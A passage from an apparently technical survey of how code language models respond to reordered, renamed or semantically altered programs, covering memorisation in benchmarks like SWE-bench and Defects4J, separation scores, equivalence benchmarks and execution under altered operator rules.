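But a condition can be new in this sense and still follow a very common pattern. `customerList == null` counts as unseen if that name never occurs with `== null` in the training data, even if many other variables do. Replacing the variable names raised the share of cases with neither version in the training data from 55% to 83%, and GraphCodeBERT then got both versions right in 59.6% of those cases. The new names made the conditions unfamiliar without changing the patterns around them. So the results on unseen cases rule out recall of the exact condition, but not a learned association between `!=` and a following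 branch that uses the variable.

Familiarity still seems to matter a great deal. On swapped code, GraphCodeBERT was right 84% to 87% of the time if the swapped condition was in its training data, and 48% to 57% of the time if it wasn't. The "swapped only" group appears to contain just 32 cases. Common conditions may also be easier for other reasons, since many are probably null checks. Familiarity with the exact condition can't explain the 28-point drop in the top row, where neither version was in the training data.

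### Distances inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the models represent programs internally. They made two new versions of each program, both with the branches swapped. In one, they also changed the operator so that the program kept its meaning. In the other, they kept the old operator, which left the text closer to the original but changed what the program did. If the models represented only the text, their representation of the second version should have been closer to that of the original.

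Instead, the version with the same meaning was closer to the original on average, by 28% in CodeBERT and 16% in GraphCodeBERT. In CodeBERT, its average distance from the original was 1.80 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.51 × 10⁻⁵ for the version with a different meaning. In GraphCodeBERT, the distances were 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.09 × 10⁻⁵. The difference had a p-value below 0.001 in both models.

A p-value that low makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference could still be small. The researchers don't report how much the distances varied between programs, so readers can't calculate a standardised effect size or tell how often the equivalent version was closer. It would also help to know how far apart two unrelated programs are.

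Rarity could also explain this result. Exchanging the branches without changing the operator often produces code that looks broken, such as a program that uses `x` just after finding that it's null. The models may place that version further from the original because it's odd, not because its meaning differs. A better comparison would use a version that has a different meaning but looks just as natural.

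### Newer tests of operand swaps

Most recent studies don't separate plain swaps from mirrored ones, which also change the operator. The code-completion test in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses one edit for both, swapping the operands and adjusting the operator if necessary. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), Le-Cong, Le and Murray asked models to write formal descriptions of Java programs. After producing a description that a checking tool could verify, models failed on edited versions of the same program 27.2% to 39.2% of the time. But operand swaps were among many kinds of edit, and they report only the combined rate.

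The bug-fixing study *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* treats plain and mirrored swaps as separate edits. Google's Gemma 2 27B fixed fewer bugs after plain equality swaps. The effect was medium-sized, and it was large when mirrored swaps were added. A plain swap keeps the same operator, so operator frequency can't explain the medium-sized effect, but the unfamiliar operand order could. Mirrored swaps affected Mistral 7B only when combined with renamed parameters. The researchers don't report an operand-swap effect for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

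They estimated these effects from programs that could contain several kinds of edit at once. With nine kinds of edit and combinations of up to three, there are 129 possible effects for each model. If they tested all 129 at the usual 5% threshold, about six would look significant by chance, so the Gemma result needs repeating.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska changed one thing at a time. One change was to swap the two sides of a comparison, such as rewriting `n % 2 == 0` as `0 == n % 2`, which a beginner would probably follow easily. With comparisons swapped, accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval appeared to fall sharply, from 86.0% to 47.9% for GPT-5.2 and from 76.8% to 50.9% for Gemini 3.

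As with loop unrolling, the drops are probably inflated, because a program with no comparison has nothing to swap. All nine models, from the weakest to the strongest, kept between 52% and 66% of their original CRUXEval score. That similarity is hard to explain if the models differ in how well they understand comparisons, but it's roughly what one would expect if around 40% of the programs had no swapped version and counted as failures. On LiveCodeBench, whose programs come from coding contests and probably contain comparisons more often, the same edit lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 16.1 points, and SemCoder, a much smaller model, gained 0.8 points.

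None of these newer tests hides the operator, so the right answer stays the same even after a mirrored swap. No published study appears to run the hidden-operator test on a current frontier model. Such a model would probably restore nearly all the operators correctly in short functions, since it constantly chooses between `<` and `<=` when it writes software. It would be more useful to compare common and rare forms of the same condition, with separate scores for plain and mirrored swaps.

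## Does a drop after reordering reveal memorised code?

If a model can fix a bug in a well-known program but fails when the code is reordered, an obvious explanation is that the program was in its training data and the model was relying on memory. Whether a drop supports that explanation depends partly on what "memorised" means, because people use the word for at least three different things and reordering doesn't affect them equally.

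### Three kinds of memorisation

The narrowest kind of memorisation is *verbatim recall*, where a model reproduces training text word for word. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested did this for some tasks in the benchmark, reproducing either the original fix or exact details of the problem description. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Reordering can disrupt verbatim recall, because a model that has learned which line follows which may fail to recall the next line when the order changes.

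Memorisation can make a model stable as well as unstable. A model can recognise a program and recall its answer, like the imaginary model that has memorised that the six-line example returns 7. A function name or an unusual number may be enough for this, without the exact text. A legal reordering keeps these clues and doesn't change the right answer, so the model can still recall it.

The loosest kind of memorisation is a *preference for common forms*, such as `i < n` over `n > i`, which doesn't involve remembering any particular program. This preference lowers performance after reordering only if the new order is rarer than the old one.

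It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it remembers something. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may work out the same fix as the original programmer from the bug report alone. A model may also remember the idea behind a fix but write the fix differently. *Excess Separability* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish storing a test item from using it, since a model may do the first without the second.

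The same paper describes a test for whether a model has seen a benchmark file, based on the order of the file's questions, which can usually be shuffled freely. A model that has never seen the file has only a 1 in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. The same test could give a false positive on the independent statements of a program, because programmers have habits, such as setting `x` before `y`, that could make the published order more probable even to a model that has never seen the program.

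Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on half the exercises in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on those exercises and 9 points on the other half. Training on reworded equivalents raised it by 2 points on those exercises and 7 on the others. In this experiment, rewording left most of the benefit of practising similar exercises but removed most of the benefit of having seen a particular one. Reordering a few statements is a much milder change, so it would probably remove less of that second benefit.

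### Coding agents on reordered projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues changed the projects in SWE-bench Verified in four ways and asked coding agents to fix the same bugs. Level 1 rewords the bug report. Level 2 consistently renames the project's files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Level 3 reorders definitions, and Level 4 rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behaviour.

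Level 3 works on unbroken runs of definitions, either functions and classes in a file or methods in a class. Any other statement stays where it is. Here is a simple run:

```
def area(s): return s.width * s.height
class Shape: ...
class Square(Shape): ...
```

`Square` extends `Shape`, so it must come after `Shape`, but `area` can go anywhere. The random topological sort described earlier can therefore produce any of three orders. To save computing time, the researchers reordered only the files that the official fix changes.

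All the agents used the same software, mini-swe-agent, with different models. The researchers made three random versions of each bug for each kind of change and averaged the results. The table shows the share of bugs fixed:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1: reworded report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2: new names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
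| Level 3: reordered definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Level 4: rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

They tested a fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, only with all four changes and only on the 300 bugs that showed the strongest signs of leaked training data. Its success rate fell from 56.7% to 42.3%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents' strong results partly reflect memory of surface cues in these projects, but reordering contributed little to the drops in success. It lowered success by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and only the drop for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant.

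The models seem to remember a lot about these bugs. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each model a bug's ID and a few parts of the bug report, without any code, then gradually revealed more of it. Human experts checked whether the model supplied details that weren't in the prompt. Every model did so for more than 65% of the bugs, for example by naming the file that needed fixing, and recalled specifics of the fix or its tests for more than 18%.

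So the models have memorised many of these bugs, yet reordering the code barely lowers their performance. This makes sense if they recognise a bug from its report and from the names in the code, neither of which Level 3 changes. Agents also find code largely by searching for names, so a function's position in a file may not matter to them. A small drop after reordering is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't relying on memorisation.

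Renaming hurt performance more, but memorisation isn't the only possible reason. `LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries, and it would slow down even a programmer who had never seen the project. To check whether their changes simply made the bugs harder to fix, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 bugs that appeared after its release. It fixed 17.27% of them both with and without the four changes.

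That fits the memorisation explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 bugs. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportion here would be four or five bugs, and chance could hide a loss that small. The agent's action counts are better evidence. With all four changes, it took 76% more actions per bug on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new bugs. The projects differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that familiarity was saving the agent a lot of searching.

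### Rewritten bugs in Java programs

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, from April 2026, tests seven models on individual Java functions. Its nine kinds of edit rename functions, parameters and variables, turn `for` loops into `while` loops, reverse `if` statements, nest `else if` branches, rewrite `i++` as `i += 1`, and swap the operands of equality and relational operators. None reorders independent statements.

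Each model attempted every bug ten times before the edits and ten times afterwards. An attempt succeeded if at least one of its proposed fixes passed the project's tests. Most of the bugs came from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection. The researchers also tested three of the models on GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from January to October 2023.

| Model | Bugs | Success before | Success after |
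|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects4J** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| **GitBug-Java** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
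| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

All the drops on Defects4J are statistically significant, but they are inflated. The table includes only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form, and this selection produces a drop even if the edits do nothing. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing each of many bugs. In ten attempts per bug, it will fix about 40% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those will be about 12.5%. If it makes ten more attempts at the same unedited bugs, the average will fall back to about 5%. This selection effect could explain almost all of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1%. It should be much smaller for Claude, which fixed most of its bugs reliably.

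Selection can't explain all of the drop, though. Claude fixed one bug in all ten attempts before the edits and in none of the ten afterwards, which is far too large a change to be luck.

To connect the drops with memory, the researchers measured the surprisal of each original file for the four open models. Low surprisal may mean that a model saw the file in training. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, lower surprisal went with larger drops. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for Llama to 0.40 for StarCoder2, and all but StarCoder2's were statistically significant. Gemma's was 0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in how these bugs rank by size of drop. Among the least familiar bugs, the drops grew again for three of the four models, which we wouldn't expect if the drops came from memory.

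The correlation could have other causes. A fix rate of 90% can fall by 90 points, but a fix rate of 10% can fall by only 10, so if familiar bugs were also easier, they would tend to show larger drops whatever the cause. Low surprisal can also mean that a file is written in a very ordinary style, and the edits may then have lowered the fix rate because the model does better on common forms, not because it had memorised the file. The researchers say that surprisal alone doesn't prove that data leaked. Still, they found that projects from an early version of Defects4J tended to have both lower surprisal and larger drops for Gemma, which fits the memorisation explanation well.

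The results on the newer bugs give mixed support. Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better after the edits, but GPT-4o mini fell by 8.7 points, more than it did on the old bugs. With only 15 to 37 bugs per model, none of these changes is statistically significant. The models could also have seen some of the newer bugs in training, because the researchers date GitBug-Java's bugs to just before the models' training cut-offs.

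### Order effects with nothing to remember

Reordering can also change a model's answer when there is no memorised answer to recall. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on whether an item belonged to a set of three or four items, using every order of each set. Order doesn't affect the correct answer, and seeing this requires no dependency analysis. Llama 3.3 70B correctly said that "East" wasn't in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) but got the same question wrong for (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).

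Such errors were rare, with overall accuracy between 94.7% and 99.9%. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the errors weren't sampling noise. Some also occurred when the question was a few lines of Python, such as `result = "North" in S`. A familiar sequence of card suits might influence a model, but some models were also sensitive to the order of plain numbers in Python code. The researchers asked for one-word answers, so models that reason first might do better.

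Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models lists of either/or statements, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The models had to decide whether all the statements could be true together and, if so, give an example of how. The researchers generated the problems themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Shuffling the statements significantly changed accuracy in all four families of problems.

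In one family, shuffling raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that adjacent related statements had formed misleading patterns. In a different test, moving one key statement to various positions in the list made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect of a reordering depends on which statements it separates or brings together. In code, moving `b = 5` down to just above `c = a + b` in the six-line example might likewise help a model slightly, because the value would then be next to the line that uses it.

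Position matters more in long inputs. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini a failing test and a list of Java methods and asked which method was most likely to contain the bug. It chose correctly for 57.4% of 501 bugs when the faulty method was first in the list, but for only 19.4% when the order was reversed. The researchers then renamed the methods to test whether memorisation was responsible. With up to 50 methods in each prompt, the gap between the two orders was 21.6 points with the original names and 20.2 with the new ones. They conclude that the effect comes from position, not leaked data.

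A random order gave about 21%, close to the result for the worst order. So the model did well when the faulty method came first, and the method's position made little difference otherwise. If a program's original order doesn't tend to put the bug early, random reordering should move the bug up about as often as down. Position effects would then change many answers without lowering the average much.

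Unfamiliar style could also cause a drop, as the results on rare operand orders suggested. The run-to-run noise described earlier could too, especially when researchers look only at cases the model originally got right.

### What would make the memorisation explanation stronger

The most useful comparison is between programs that a model could have seen in training and programs that appeared after its cut-off. If researchers edit both groups in the same way, they can estimate the effect of memory as

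effect of memory = drop on older programs − drop on newer programs

Chen and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4-mini give a difference of 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points for all four changes together. They didn't report this comparison for reordering alone. If GitBug-Java counts as new, the program-repair figures give differences of about 5 points for Claude and 6 for GPT-4o, but −3 for GPT-4o mini.

The two groups of programs also need to be equally difficult. Wu and colleagues removed bugs from SWE-bench Verified if the fix, or something equivalent, was already in the project's code at the model's training cut-off. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% on all 500 bugs to 74.7% on the 174 that remained. But 15% of the remaining bugs take a programmer more than an hour to fix, compared with 9% of the original set. If the agent had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it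 would have scored 76.3% on the remaining bugs. So more than half of the drop comes from the harder mix of bugs.

One way around this would be to test two models with different training cut-offs on programs that appeared between the two dates. Only the later model could have seen those programs, and their difficulty would be the same for both. If reordering caused a larger drop for the later model on these programs, but an equal drop for both models on programs that neither had seen, memorisation would be the most likely explanation.

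Even programs that appeared after the cut-off may resemble programs in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found at least one equivalent of every MBPP exercise. No single published method they tried for filtering out test items removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. Comparing programs by date can therefore reveal memory of particular programs, but it will miss familiarity with common kinds of program, because that familiarity helps a model on old and new programs alike.

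## Do models notice reorderings that change the result?

A test made up only of reorderings that preserve meaning can't detect a model that repeats a remembered answer. SpecEval has this weakness because all five kinds of change that Ma and colleagues make to its Java programs, including swaps of independent statements, preserve meaning.

Researchers therefore need a *matched control*. For each legal reordering, they need a breaking reordering of the same program that moves about as much text, about as far, in about the same place. In the six-line example, `a = a * 2` can move up one line or down one line:

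```
Up one line (returns 7)     Down one line (returns 4)

a = 3                       a = 3
a = a * 2                   b = 5
b = 5                       c = a + b
c = a + b                   a = a * 2
b = b - 1                   b = b - 1
return c - b                return c - b
```

Both versions differ from the original by one swap of neighbouring lines and contain the same words. If a model keeps its answer for the first and changes it for the second, the amount of editing can't explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues used the same idea when they compared distances inside models.

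### A separation score

One number can combine the two halves of the test:

separation = share of answers that change after meaning-altering edits − share that change after meaning-preserving edits

This equals sensitivity + stability − 1. Doctors use the same formula, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. Here is how some imaginary models would score, in percentage points:

| Imaginary model | Changes after legal reorderings | Changes after breaking reorderings | Separation |
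|---|---|---|---|
| Traces every line | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Always answers 7 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ignores the order of lines | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Guesses a digit from 0 to 9 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If a model ignores order but its answers are partly random, they will sometimes change, but equally often after both kinds of edit, so its separation will still be zero on average. The score therefore corrects for the run-to-run noise that makes stability hard to interpret.

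A difference in how often a model changes its answers after legal and breaking edits shows that it follows the program's meaning only if the two kinds of edit are well matched. Suppose a model changes 5% of its answers for each line that moves, whatever the effect on the program. If the legal edits move one line and the breaking edits move six, the model changes 5% of its answers after legal edits and 30% after breaking ones, a gap of 25 points, without following the meaning.

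A model can achieve perfect separation and still give wrong answers. An untrained SymC network would probably score close to 100 points while proposing meaningless function names, so researchers also need to check accuracy on both versions.

### What EMPICA found

Nguyen and colleagues measured both halves in 2024 with a framework called EMPICA. They asked four models to solve the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark in Java and Python. They then edited each model's own solutions and asked that model about the edited code, so that an unfamiliar coding style wouldn't put the model at a disadvantage.

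Four kinds of edit preserved the program's meaning: converting between `for` and `while` loops, reversing an `if` condition and swapping its branches, renaming variables, and reordering a function's parameters. The other four changed it: negating a condition, removing a condition so that the code under it always runs, replacing an arithmetic operator, and deleting the line that gives a variable its value.

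These are the averages over all four models and both languages:

| Task | Change after preserving edits | Change after altering edits | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Naming functions | 45% | 57% | 12 |
| Predicting outputs | 36% | 47% | 11 |

For summaries, the percentages measure how much the text differed on average, not how many answers changed. By that rough measure, the models did no better than a model that gives every program the same summary. In output prediction, the average separation was 11 points (47 − 36), ranging from 4 for Code Llama on Python to 17 for DeepSeek-Coder on Java.

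Part of the 11 points may reflect the size of the edits. The published results for DeepSeek-Coder include one fairly well-matched pair of edits. Both negate a condition, but one also swaps the branches, so the program behaves the same. In output prediction, this harmless edit changed 32% of the model's answers in Java and 48% in Python, while the harmful one changed 38% and 50%, only 6 and 2 points more. Removing the condition altogether changed 52% and 62%, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this edit stands out because it alters more of the code's structure.

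The gap between the same pair was much larger in function naming, at 35 points in Java and 15 in Python. DeepSeek-Coder could evidently detect a negated condition, even if it often failed to work out the consequences for a particular input. The comparison is imperfect because only conditions with an `else` branch can have their branches swapped.

A perfect model wouldn't have scored 100 points in output prediction either, because an altered program can still return its old value on a given input. If that happened in 30% of cases, a model that traced every program correctly would score 70. Deleting a variable's definition can also leave the model with no right value to predict, as in Nguyen and colleagues' example, where the edited function can't run.

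Nguyen and colleagues also compared functions that the models had originally written correctly with ones that contained mistakes. On correct functions, the models proposed similar names after 84% of preserving edits and different names after 30% of altering edits, a separation of 14 points. On incorrect functions, the figures were 77% and 35%, a separation of 12 points. Since the separations are so close, the models mostly just changed their answers more often on incorrect code, whatever the edit did. Nguyen and colleagues instead conclude that models are more robust on correct code and more sensitive on incorrect code.

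EMPICA provides no direct evidence about statement order. Its only reordering concerns parameters, and the results for output prediction leave even that out.

### Can models identify dependencies?

In a more direct test, Nguyen and colleagues asked their four models to list every pair of dependent statements and compared the lists with those from Joern, a program analysis tool. The models did poorly on control dependencies, with F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.55, and almost completely failed on data dependencies, where no model scored above 0.07.

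These models can probably track, to some extent, how values pass from line to line. DeepSeek-Coder solved about 71% of the HumanEval problems in Python, which would be very hard without using the right variables in the right order. Models can apparently use dependencies that they can't list on request. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) reports a similar gap. Models were poor at producing data-flow graphs and other analyses of a program's structure, but good at writing, translating and summarising code. Training them on these analyses improved their performance on the simpler analyses but didn't improve their coding.

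Newer models are much better at answering questions about dependencies. *CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,553 questions built from 180 functions in C/C++, Java and Python. For some questions, the model must decide whether one variable's value depends on another's, directly or through other variables. If it answers yes, it must also give a *trace*, a chain of direct dependencies that connects the two. For others, it must list everything that a variable depends on, and an answer counts only if the list is exactly right.

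The researchers tested ten models on a smaller set of 1,584 questions. These are some of the results for data dependencies:

| Model | Judging pairs (F1) | Correct traces | Complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.2% | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 90.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 76.9% | 69.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 61.9% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.2% | 39.5% | 3.0% |

Always answering yes would give an F1 of about 52% on these pairs, so Llama's 63% is weak. But o3's 93% is strong. Some of its errors may be debatable, since the two people who checked the labels agreed only 87.5% of the time before a third settled their disagreements.

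Xie and colleagues emphasise how badly models do at complete lists, but much of that comes from the strict scoring. A variable in these questions has 7.7 sources on average. A model that got each source right 91% of the time, independently, would get about 49% of such lists completely right, which is Gemini's score. Gemini also got 76% of control-dependency lists right, which average 4.0 items, and 27% of lists that combine both kinds of influence, which average 17.0. Both scores correspond to about 93% per item. Gemini's accuracy on individual items therefore seems to have been roughly constant, and longer lists gave it more chances to make a mistake.

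A more worrying result for reordering concerns loops, where a line can depend on one below it:

```
for i in range(3):
    y = x + 1
    x = y * 2
```

From the second iteration on, `y` gets its value from the `x` on the last line. When the source came after the line it affects, F1 scores dropped by up to 49.5%, with Claude 3.7 dropping the most. Xie and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards reading from left to right. Assuming that earlier lines affect later ones works well in ordinary code, but a model that relies on this too heavily will misjudge which lines in a loop can move.

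CoRe's data questions also cover only one of the reasons two lines may have to stay in order. They test whether a model can tell where a value comes from, which is a read-after-write dependency. They don't cover write-after-read dependencies, such as the one that keeps `b = b - 1` below `c = a + b` in the six-line example. A model could answer every question about the original program correctly and still fail to recognise that swapping those two lines changes the value of `c`.

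### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

Another way to test sensitivity is to show a model two programs and ask whether they do the same thing. The separation score works here too if "not equivalent" counts as a changed answer.

In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 small Python programs, including a Fibonacci function and a sorting routine. They made three equivalent versions of each by adding unnecessary copies of variables, replacing constants with expressions of equal value, or both. For example, `n = n - 1` might become `tmp = n - 1` followed by `n = tmp`. They then put a small bug into the original and each equivalent version. Most of the altered programs therefore have a close match that differs only by the bug.

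They asked seven chatbots to compare the versions with the original, repeating each prompt ten times in January and February 2025. One prompt simply asked whether the functions were equivalent. Another added a hint that described the kinds of rewriting. These are the results when the prompt included both equivalent and buggy versions:

| | Right on equivalent versions | Right on buggy versions | Separation |
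|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, no hint | 54.4% | 93.5% | 48 |
| Average of seven, with hint | 67.5% | 93.0% | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with hint | 83.0% | 96.4% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with hint | 40.0% | 93.6% | 34 |

The chatbots were good at rejecting buggy programs partly because they rejected so many programs in general. Adding the buggy versions to the prompt made this worse. Without a hint, accuracy on the same equivalent versions fell from 62.3% to 54.4%. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* found a similar pattern when thirteen models compared programs for quantum computers. The models reliably detected non-equivalent programs but had much more trouble recognising equivalent ones.

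The models in EMPICA had the opposite problem with summaries, which hardly changed when the code's meaning did. So whether a model seems too sensitive or too stable depends a lot on how researchers ask the question. Asking "are these equivalent?" prompts a model to look for differences in a way that asking for two separate summaries doesn't. Separation, the difference between the two rates, is more informative than either rate alone because a general tendency to say "different" raises both.

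The hint that the versions had been rewritten by harmless methods helped the chatbots separate harmless rewrites from buggy ones. It was misleading for the buggy versions, yet accuracy on those barely fell. However, all these results come from 11 programs. Repeating each prompt ten times gives a better estimate for those programs but doesn't show how the chatbots would do on others. All the chatbots got every comparison right for two of the programs, and the one that caused the most trouble matches patterns between data types.

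Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, used far more programs, with 2,400 pairs in six categories. Half the pairs in each category are equivalent, so accuracy is the average of stability and sensitivity, and

separation = 2 × accuracy − 1

OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the 19 models, with 82.3% accuracy, or a separation of about 65 points. It scored 96.5% when the only harmless change was renaming variables, and 60.8% on CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips. The equivalent CUDA pairs come from a compiler that rearranges loops and memory use to make the code faster, so the reordering is much more extensive than swapping two lines.

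The category with the best control uses C programs that average 541 lines. The researchers make equivalent pairs by deleting code that never has any effect, and non-equivalent pairs by deleting code that does. Both edits remove text, so a model has to work out whether the missing code mattered. Accuracy averaged 49.0%, no better than chance, although o4-mini reached 76.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 38.5%, which is too far below 50% on 400 pairs to be explained by random guessing, so it must have relied on some clue that tended to be misleading.

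Cao and colleagues found that, across the benchmark, models tended to use textual similarity as one such clue, calling similar programs equivalent and dissimilar ones non-equivalent. As similarity rose, they did better on equivalent pairs and worse on non-equivalent ones. Legal and breaking reorderings both leave the text almost unchanged, so a model with this tendency would do well on legal reorderings and badly on breaking ones. A matched control exposes the tendency because the legal and breaking versions are equally similar to the original.

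An edit that changes a program's result can leave the text closer to the original than an edit that doesn't. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) included both kinds in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* Changing `a > b` to `b < a` is harmless, while changing it to `a < b` is harmful but alters only one symbol. They measured how well eight open models ranked equivalent pairs above non-equivalent ones across these and many other edits. A random ranking would score about 42%, and simple measures of text overlap scored between 48% and 55%. Seven of the eight models scored no higher than 51%, while the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 71%. The 7-billion and 34-billion versions scored 44% and 47%, so the 71% may be due more to the scoring method than to any real difference in understanding. These models are also small and old.

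CETBench, the benchmark from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, comes closest to testing whether models notice reorderings that change the result, because it swaps both independent and dependent statements. But it combines its edits at random, so it doesn't pair a swap that preserves dependencies with a swap of the same size in the same place that changes the result. SpecEval, EMPICA and EquiBench don't make that comparison either, so none of these studies measures how well models distinguish the two kinds of reordering.

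The newest models tested in CoRe and EquiBench date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A current frontier model would probably tell the two versions of the six-line example apart every time, but it's harder to guess how well it would do on programs of several hundred lines. *CoRE* (2026), a different benchmark with nearly the same name as CoRe, still reports a "pronounced robustness gap" when eight leading models reason about equivalent implementations. That result is evidence about stability and doesn't show whether the models notice harmful changes.

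### Training for stability can reduce sensitivity

Making a model more stable can make it worse at noticing changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Researchers had long known that a classifier can change its answer after a tiny change that doesn't affect what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which the classifier keeps its answer after a small change that does affect what the picture shows, and found that defences against the first error made the second more common.

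Some of the classifiers were mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer if the picture changed by less than a certain amount. The researchers found changes within that limit that turned the picture into something else, according to human judges. Because of the guarantee, the classifier still had to give the changed pictures their original labels, which were now wrong.

The same thing can happen with code. Suppose a model is guaranteed to keep its answer whenever two neighbouring lines are swapped. The five assignments in the six-line example allow four such swaps, two legal and two breaking. If the model answers 7 for the original, it must also answer 7 for all four swapped versions, and it will be wrong about the two breaking ones. Further training could not fix this without removing the guarantee.

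SymC avoids this conflict by limiting its guarantee to legal reorderings, which never change the right answer. The trade-off arises when people define a harmless change by how little text it affects. It can also arise by accident, because many published rewriting tools sometimes change what a program does, as Hort and colleagues found. Training a model to treat those rewrites as equivalent to the originals would teach it to ignore real differences.

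Correct training pairs don't entirely remove the risk of excessive stability. Tramèr and colleagues trace it to features of the data that predict the right answer and are very hard to disturb. In code, a function's name is such a feature. A model rewarded for accuracy and stability on legal reorderings could learn to rely on names even more.

A team that trains a model this way should therefore measure sensitivity before and after training. If stability rose from 80% to 95% while sensitivity fell from 70% to 50%, the model would look much more robust on a test of legal reorderings, but its separation would drop from 50 points to 45.

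## Can models work out results when familiar patterns no longer help?

Suppose a programming language used `+` for multiplication. In the six-line example, `a` still doubles to 6, but `c = a + b` now sets `c` to 6 × 5 = 30. Then `b` drops to 4, and the program returns 26. A model that can trace code should be able to apply the new rule and answer 26, but one that has memorized the program, or learned what such lines usually produce, will probably still answer 7.

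A right answer to this kind of question is strong evidence that a model can work out results, because neither memory nor habit leads to 26. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model could trace every line and still answer 7 by giving `+` its ordinary meaning out of habit. In stability tests, by contrast, a failure is more informative than a pass.

### Executing programs under altered rules

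Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They used a small C-like language and put its complete rules in the prompt as formal logic. One rule, in plain English, is that if both sides of `+` are numbers, the expression becomes their sum.

The rules come in two notations. *Small-step semantics* splits a calculation into the smallest possible steps, so addition alone needs three rules: one for working out the left side, one for the right side, and one for adding the results. *K semantics* takes larger steps and covers the same language with 36 rules instead of 78.

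The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. In one version, operators swap meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". Under these rules, the six-line example returns 2 if division drops the remainder. In the other version, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual operators and keywords. Models have probably seen these letters so rarely that they have no learned patterns for them and must look up each one's meaning.

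The main task was to predict the final value of every variable in a program. The table shows how often some of the models predicted every value correctly on 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines. The researchers had replaced the variable names with random strings so that the names provided no clues.

| Model | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: ordinary | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
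|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% | 77% | 2% | 48% |

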